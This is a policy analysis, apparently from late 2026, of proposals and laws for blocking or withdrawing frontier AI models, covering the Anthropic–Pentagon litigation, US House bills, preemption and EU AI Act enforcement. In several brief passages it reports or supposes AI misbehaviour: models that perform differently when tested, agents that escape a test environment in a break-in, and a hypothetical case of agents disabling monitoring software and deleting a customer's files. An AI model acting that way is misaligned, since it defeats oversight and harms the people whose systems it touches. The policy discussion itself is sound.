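George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. A few firms gain a lot from a rule that keeps out competitors, so they lobby for it, while each customer loses too little to fight it. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit in this way.

Stout worries that review will become a bottleneck that only the richest companies can get through. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he also expects a voluntary process to become coercive, because officials who apply secret tests could later use them to pressure companies over lawful content. He cites as precedents the 1990s export controls on encryption and the Clipper Chip, a government-backed encryption chip to which officials would have held a spare key. The Clipper Chip is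 an awkward example because hardly anyone bought it and the government soon gave up on it. The export controls are a better example of government slowing innovation, because for years American companies could sell only weakened encryption abroad.

The usual reply is to exempt small companies, which is easy at first, since few of them can afford to train a frontier model. But the exemption has to define "small", and the definition can go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the world's best reasoning models. They would let an agency update the definition, but that gives lobbyists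 a second chance to influence it.

Anthropic's experience in June is some evidence against simple regulatory capture, because the company most often accused of wanting regulation was the first to lose its models to regulation. But a rule can protect the leading companies as a group and still hurt one of them. Regulators can also become too friendly with the companies they review, because a government with few experts of its own will borrow them from those companies, and some officials will hope to work there later.

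### Political favouritism

A gatekeeper can also use its power to help friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, so that it gets the newest models and the Democratic National Committee does not. The Cato Institute, from the other side of politics, fears that a president could withdraw a model he considered "too woke" and call it a security risk. Nobody has shown that either has happened. Both organisations' main objection is that the public might never find out if it did.

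A dispute about military contracts provides better evidence. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not think Claude was safe for either. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

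On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to label the company a danger to national security or to compel its help as indispensable. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

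Officials had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got two different answers.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two judges to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
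| Did officials punish Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No, they were responding to its refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of a proper hearing beforehand | Unconstitutional | Harmless |
| Result | Permanent ban on using the label under this law | The label stands |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memo, which an official wrote after the government had taken two of them. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because the company had criticized it in the press. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, but not that it may impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

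The appeals court took the government's worries more seriously. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They held that the law requires no bad intent, though the dissenting judge disagreed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that on the majority's reasoning a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer for not paying might also be a supply-chain risk.

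On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to it because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

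In this dispute the government was acting as Anthropic's customer, not as a gatekeeper. But the same government also reviews Anthropic's models before release, so the company has to bargain over one matter with officials who can hurt it in the other. Defenders of government control can point to the California court as evidence that courts will stop abuses, though its final judgment took six months. A company whose model earns most of its money in the first few months could win such a case and still lose much of what the model was worth.

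### Free-speech limits on licensing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what even a fair gatekeeper could do. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. A rule requiring permission to release a model could be a prior restraint if the model, or what people make with it, counts as speech.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) predicts that judges will treat the parts of a model differently. The First Amendment probably protects training code, because engineers write and discuss it, but probably not the weights, because they instruct a machine and no person can read them as an argument. The paper draws on a 1990s case about an encryption program, in which appeals judges protected the code that people read but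 not the version that only a computer uses, though that ruling does not bind other courts. It also predicts that judges will protect text that a person produces with a model, because the person is speaking through a tool.

A licensing system can restrict speech and still be lawful if it has four safeguards:

1. Clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. A prompt decision.
3. Access to a court.
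4. A burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The current American review would do badly on this list. Its standards are secret, and the executive order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. If a company sued, the government's best defence would be that the review is voluntary, so the company would first have to prove that officials had forced it to take part. The Cato Institute adds that a company can hardly challenge reasons that officials never publish.

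The legal standard also depends on what a reviewer tests for. A rule that applies regardless of what a model's output is about has to be substantially related to an important government interest. Mark and Scher think that safety tests could meet this standard, as many earlier rules on software have. A rule against particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, has to meet a stricter standard. The government must have a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than that interest requires. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack. A bioweapons rule could therefore well survive, but a rule against "woke" answers would have much less chance.

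Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous AI, so they may be optimistic about what courts will accept. Even so, they advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment strongly protects AI models. They consider a ban on development legally riskier than licensing, and warn that the ordinary rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

### Building capacity before writing rules

Several of these failures come from a government acting before it knows enough. Winter and Bullock therefore propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They assume a real possibility that AI will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and within ten years. On that assumption, almost any public spending that could improve the outcome is worth it, even if a given programme has a 95 per cent chance of achieving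 nothing. They want governments to spend very freely on preparation but be careful about anything that slows innovation.

Under the programme, leading developers would first report test results and security measures to the government in confidence. Under an earlier federal proposal, this would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. Independent auditors and legal protection for employees who report dangers would follow. Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and more money, since Britain's equivalent gets roughly ten times as much funding. The government would also pay experts more and keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies.

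Winter and Bullock prefer this to early rules because governments have usually been bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress regulated digital home taping, and personal computers soon made the law mostly irrelevant. Rules are also hard to remove once an industry has adapted to them.

One objection is that a government with more capacity will find more reasons to use it. The authors reply that testing models and hiring experts give officials little power to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, and cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an example of the danger. Evidence from drug regulation gives their reply some support, because the FDA reviewed drugs faster after it hired more reviewers.

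The more serious objection is that there may not be enough time to build this capacity. Winter and Bullock themselves say it takes years, and that preparation may no longer be enough if dangerous AI is about to arrive. Six weeks after they published their essay on 20 April 2026, Trump ordered a review of new models. Ten days later the government forced one off the market, although CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the crisis under orders not to work. In Gan's example for his model of the race, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months, less time than many agencies need to hire a team and write a regulation.

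Winter and Bullock answer that a sudden emergency makes government capacity more valuable, because a well-informed government can respond less harshly. That is true if the capacity already exists. If it does not, a government could pass a few simple rules with an expiry date while its agencies are still hiring, though a later Congress might renew the rules out of habit.

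## Laws that would let a government block or withdraw a model

No federal statute lets an official stop an AI model solely because it is dangerous, which is why the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Members of Congress and two AI companies have since proposed ways to grant that power. None of the proposals had become law by December, and they differ on how early the government could act and whom it would have to convince.

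### The parts of a blocking power

A law of this kind has to settle eight things:

1. **Coverage.** Most proposals use a threshold of computing power, money or both, because officials can check these before anyone has tested the model.
2. **Trigger.** The government might act after a failed test, when a disaster is likely, or only after something has gone wrong.
3. **Testing.** A government body, a private evaluator or the company itself can examine the model.
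4. **Decision.** A regulator, a cabinet secretary or a judge can have the final say.
5. **Proof.** Either the company has to show that the model is safe or the government has to show that it is dangerous.
6. **Time limit.** An order can lapse by itself or last until someone lifts it.
7. **Appeal.** A company may be able to challenge an order, and the model may have to stay off in the meantime.
8. **Internal use.** The power may or may not reach a model that only the company's own staff use.

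The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they were for GPT-6 Astra. An inconclusive test keeps a model off the market if the company has to prove the model is safe, but not if the government has to prove it is dangerous.

### The aviation model

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants to regulate them much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying, with the government able to block a model's release or reverse it. A new aircraft design needs the FAA's approval before it can carry passengers, and the agency can ground the aircraft later. It approved the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, then grounded it in March 2019 after two crashes had killed 346 people.

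The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but only at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. An independent evaluator would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

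The comparison with aircraft is useful but imperfect, because an aircraft maker has to show that its design meets detailed published standards, and frontier AI has no comparable standards yet. Some models can also detect that they are being tested and may perform better as a result, which is not a problem when testing a wing. Amodei himself expects that the comparison may stop working, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems become more like nuclear material than like aircraft.

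The draft bill that Anthropic was showing to lawmakers in October is much narrower than the company's June framework. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which followed a report in Politico, the government could suspend a model only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

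An FAA that could ground an aircraft only if a crash was imminent and a judge approved would be much weaker than the regulator Amodei described. Anthropic says its draft is consistent with its framework, which did suggest that policymakers could start with a lighter approach. Losing Fable and Mythos may also have made the company more wary of officials. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge evidence of the jailbreak before the models went offline, instead of only describing it to Anthropic.

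### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The leading bill in the House began as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Under the draft, large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. Those that did not comply would face fines and court injunctions, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). An injunction can make a company follow its plan, but that only helps if the plan is good. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft would also have written CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's standards would have been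 voluntary.

As many as eight House committees would have had to consider the draft, so its authors split it up, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". For the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the process would run as follows:

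1. The developer hires a private verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed. This body reports on the developer's safety measures at least every six months.
2. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it tells the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
3. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lapses after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
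4. To keep the model off for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.
5. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) is the source for the time limits and the hearing. Each order must also state what would end it, which Anthropic's June letter apparently did not. An order can apply to everyone or only to certain users or uses, and it can last only until the company adds a particular safeguard. It also covers modified versions of the model, but it binds outsiders only if they know about the order and are acting together with the developer, so a stranger who had already downloaded open weights could keep using them.

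The bill's most important phrase, "imminent catastrophic risk," is hard to interpret. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be imminent, not the disaster, so a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing an epidemic next year might qualify today.

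Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, reads the bill more narrowly. It supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". A court might well agree with Fathom's reading, because the word "imminent" adds very little under the literal reading. Congress could remove the doubt by stating how likely the harm must be and within what period.

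### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), another U.S. House bill, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, but only after an incident. Incidents would include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They would also include some events that harm nobody, such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

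The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. No reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the bill sets no expiry date for it. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The bill covers systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million, but its revenue test might exempt the newest models. The test covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, a new one has no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not apply until the model was no longer at the frontier. Homeland Security could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days.

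### A compulsory test without a veto

In OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test the most capable models before public release, but it could not block them. It would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could launch without penalty. OpenAI wants CAISI to get the necessary staff and money before the tests become compulsory.

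Publication would put some pressure on a developer, since few companies would want to launch a model the government had publicly called dangerous. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not been through a recognised safety evaluation. But a company that was sure of its judgement, or desperate to keep up with a rival, could still release the model.

| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft | OpenAI's blueprint |
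|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Over $100 million of computing power; $500 million in revenue the year before | Frontier models | The most capable models |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened | Imminent risk on the same scale | A planned public release |
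| Who tests | A licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | No test beforehand | A private evaluator from a government register | CAISI |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge | The company |
| Proof | Written finding, which the Secretary must defend at a hearing | The Secretary's determination that an incident occurred | Commerce must persuade the judge | None, since CAISI only advises |
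| Time limit | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None | Not reported | A deadline for CAISI's test |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal courts | Reconsideration, then an appeals court | Normally an appeals court | Nothing to appeal |
| Internal use | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Regular outside assessments, but no power to stop it |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress | A company proposal | A company proposal |

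The Senate had made less progress. Its majority leader, John Thune, had drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The News International. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. An earlier Senate bill, from 2024, would have created a special regulator called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, but it never became law.

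### One model under two bills

A hypothetical model shows how differently the two House bills would work. Training it took $300 million of computing power and more than 10²⁶ operations, and its developer is large enough to face the strictest duties in both bills. Officials also treat the model as a new version of a product that earned billions last year, so it meets the revenue test.

In a hypothetical case, a company finished training a model three weeks ago, its staff are using the model for research, and a public launch is two weeks away. An outside verifier finds that the model can guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards are easy to get around. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could stop both the launch and the internal use. A provisional order followed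 by a final one could keep the model off for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could do nothing because no incident has happened, so the company could launch on schedule.

Now suppose the company fixes the problem and launches. Four months later, agents running on the model disable a customer's monitoring software and delete its files, costing the customer $5 million. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could immediately restrict the model or shut it down, as long as the response was proportionate, because a model subverting monitoring counts as an incident regardless of the damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but the Secretary could issue an order only after finding that the model might soon cause harm hundreds of times worse.

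*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, complains that the government would learn about many incidents under the bill but could act only on large events. The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite weakness, because an official who knew that a disaster was coming would have to wait for it to happen before acting. Congress could pass both, but a company might then have to deal with two departments that disagreed about the same model.

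The FRONTIER Act might not have prevented the June export-control letter. If a frontier model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the act's emergency power would be the only way federal officials could restrict it on that basis. But the June letter cited military intelligence and emerging technology, so officials could say they were acting on other grounds. Anthropic's draft would close this loophole if its final wording is as broad as press reports suggest.

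### The gap for internal deployment

Laws usually regulate products at the point of sale, so a power tied to public release would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have applied either, because it covers technology that a company makes available to third parties. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the agents were being tested at the time. The government could reply that structured testing takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the company would still have a decent argument that the exclusion applied.

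Of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act deals directly with internal use. It would have required OpenAI to report the break-in by 23 July, three days after the company traced it to its own agents. An emergency order could also have stopped the company's staff from using the model, though the Secretary would have needed evidence of a danger far greater than the break-in.

The bill does less to ensure that officials learn of a danger before it causes an incident. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it gives the model to outsiders. For internal use, large developers must normally send the government a summary of their risk assessments every three months. A company could finish training a model the day after sending one summary and use the model for almost three months, perhaps to train its successor, before the next summary was due.

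The bill's requirements for large developers would also not apply to a company that sells nothing, because a large developer must have more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory that spent $5 billion of investors' money, earned nothing and used its models only internally would not need a safety framework, an audit or a quarterly summary. It would still have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could issue an order against it, but officials might not learn that the model existed until something went wrong. Congress could close this gap by changing "both" to "either" in the definition, as Anthropic's June framework in effect does.

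An order that stopped a company from using its own model internally might halt most of its programming, and government access to unreleased models would create another place from which spies could steal them. Requiring companies to report a new model within a few days of first using it internally would burden them much less than a ban and would give the Secretary some warning.

### Bills from the companies they would regulate

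Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote one of these proposals, and both companies would have to obey the resulting law. Their proposals give some grounds for suspecting that they asked for rules that suit them. OpenAI proposed a test that could not stop its releases, and Anthropic proposed a power that officials could rarely use.

The shared wording is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic's October draft and the FRONTIER Act have the same threshold of 50 people and $1 billion and the same 72-hour deadline, but the FRONTIER Act came first. The 50-person threshold had appeared even earlier in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives. The News International notes that the clause also resembles California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic supported. So the company may have influenced the threshold indirectly, but its October draft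 largely copied what lawmakers had already written.

The differences between a company's text and the bill before Congress are more informative. Anthropic's text has a judge make the decision instead of the Secretary, which would help any developer that a hostile official singled out, including Anthropic. In June it had proposed a computing threshold ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's, which would cover more of its competitors, and fines based on worldwide revenue, which would hurt the leading companies most. Together, these proposals don't look like a simple attempt to hold back smaller rivals. Congress needs the companies' technical knowledge in any case, and it can take their drafts seriously as long as it gets comparable help from people who don't work for them.

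### Whether federal law should override state law

The hardest dispute is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject, and has little to do with blocking models. The Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. A safety group also objected that the act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

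The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would have barred states from adding new duties for AI developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports, which would have affected the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. The full text was still not public ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

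Technology companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure deserves little weight, because most of it is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The small-business argument is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, since a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations affects only a handful of large companies.

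Opponents of federal preemption fear that Congress will override state laws with a weak federal one and then fail to update it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state borders and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who also spoke, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

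Anthropic and OpenAI fall between these camps. In June, Anthropic opposed preempting state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Its October draft is weaker than that framework but would still override some state laws, so the company seems to have softened its position. OpenAI would let federal law replace state rules on frontier safety but leave states free to act on subjects such as protecting young people.

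The case for exclusive federal control is stronger for blocking a model than for requiring audits or disclosure. A developer can satisfy two states that want different reports by writing two reports. If one state orders a model withdrawn and another allows it, the company may have to check where each user lives or withdraw the model everywhere, and withdrawing it everywhere would let the strictest state decide for the whole country.

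### The polls and the 2026 election

In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). In an exit poll after the November election, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

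Both numbers are large, but neither measures how many people want the government to be able to block a model. Someone can think AI is moving too fast but trust officials even less than companies. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres, so a voter angry about a noisy data centre or a high electricity bill counted the same as one who feared rogue agents. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres on the same day, which suggests that local complaints explain a good part of the 56 per cent.

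The election gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Before the election, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump opposed regulation. The new majorities make hearings and committee votes much easier to arrange, but the president can still veto legislation.

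| To pass a bill | Votes needed, if everyone votes | Republicans needed, if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 of 435 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

Some Republicans might cooperate. The FRONTIER Act had Republican sponsors, Thune and Cruz had helped draft a Senate bill, and in November members of both parties formed a House caucus on AI safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. But lawmakers still hadn't agreed on the main contents of a bill or on preemption. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends in early January will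 lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Preemption of state law makes a federal bill harder to enact. Trahan's revision should please Democrats who want to keep strong state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to it, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trump would probably veto a bill that passed with only Democratic votes. A bill he would sign might need to override more state law, since his administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

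A blocking power also poses a problem for Democrats because it would go to Trump's officials. The July FRONTIER Act gives the decision to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whom House Democrats are investigating over whether Nvidia holdings linked to his family affected his decisions. Democrats may therefore find Anthropic's idea of having a federal judge decide more attractive than they would under a president of their own party, even though it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

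## How the European Union and China control release

The European Union and China already have laws in force on the release of AI models. In the EU, a company can launch a frontier model without prior approval, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can later restrict it or take it off the market. In China, a company needs the regulator's approval before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the approval tests mostly concern forbidden content rather than whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

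### Which models the EU regulates most strictly

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the rules for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that match the most advanced ones and could do harm across the EU. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has the necessary capabilities. That threshold is a tenth of the American FRONTIER Act's. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which matters because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

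A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training. *Article 52* lets the developer argue that its model is an exception, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the strict rules stop applying only if the Commission accepts the argument. The developer does not have to wait for permission to launch at any point in this procedure.

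### What the developer must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also:

- test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
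- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

Most of the leading companies do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed it, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

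The developer runs the tests and is the first to judge whether the risks are acceptable. Under the Code, it gives the AI Office a detailed report when it puts a model on the market. It must reassess the model after a material change, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the developer also decides which changes are material. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

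Developers who release a model's weights openly are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. In the Commission's view, someone who modifies a downloaded model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. Retraining a model until it stops refusing harmful requests takes far less computing power, so a person who did this and shared the result would normally have no duties under these rules.

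### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask developers to comply but could not punish them. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the following powers.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To check whether a developer is following the rules | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | If the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts |
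| Measures | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Require the developer to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Interim order | In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the rules | Keep the model off the market before formal proceedings begin |
| Fine | After giving the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings | Charge up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

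A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, notes in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that refusing a request for information or obstructing an evaluation is itself punishable.

The Commission's power to evaluate models is unusually broad. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), European Commission officials can demand the weights, the source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also require the developer to stop recording how officials use the model. According to Zvi, evaluators embedded at American companies have not received such full access. Before August, the Commission had to rely on persuasion, and The Next Web reports that it asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for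 months before the company agreed in June.

The European Commission needs less evidence to withdraw a model than American officials would under the FRONTIER Act. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act does not require an imminent catastrophe. The Commission can require fixes for a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but the article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

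The power to issue interim orders is less secure because it appears in the implementing regulation the Commission adopted in July 2026, not in Article 93. A company that received an order might argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted.

The European Commission's edition of *Article 92*, which governs evaluations, does not require a review before release, although The Next Web describes the EU as demanding one. A developer that has notified the Commission and done its own tests can launch without hearing back. The Commission could use an interim order to stop a launch it knew about, but only if it acted before the release and showed an apparent breach.

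### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office still prefers to begin with informal talks. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents AI developers in dealings with the office.

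Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's break-ins. It had already read the documents that the two companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

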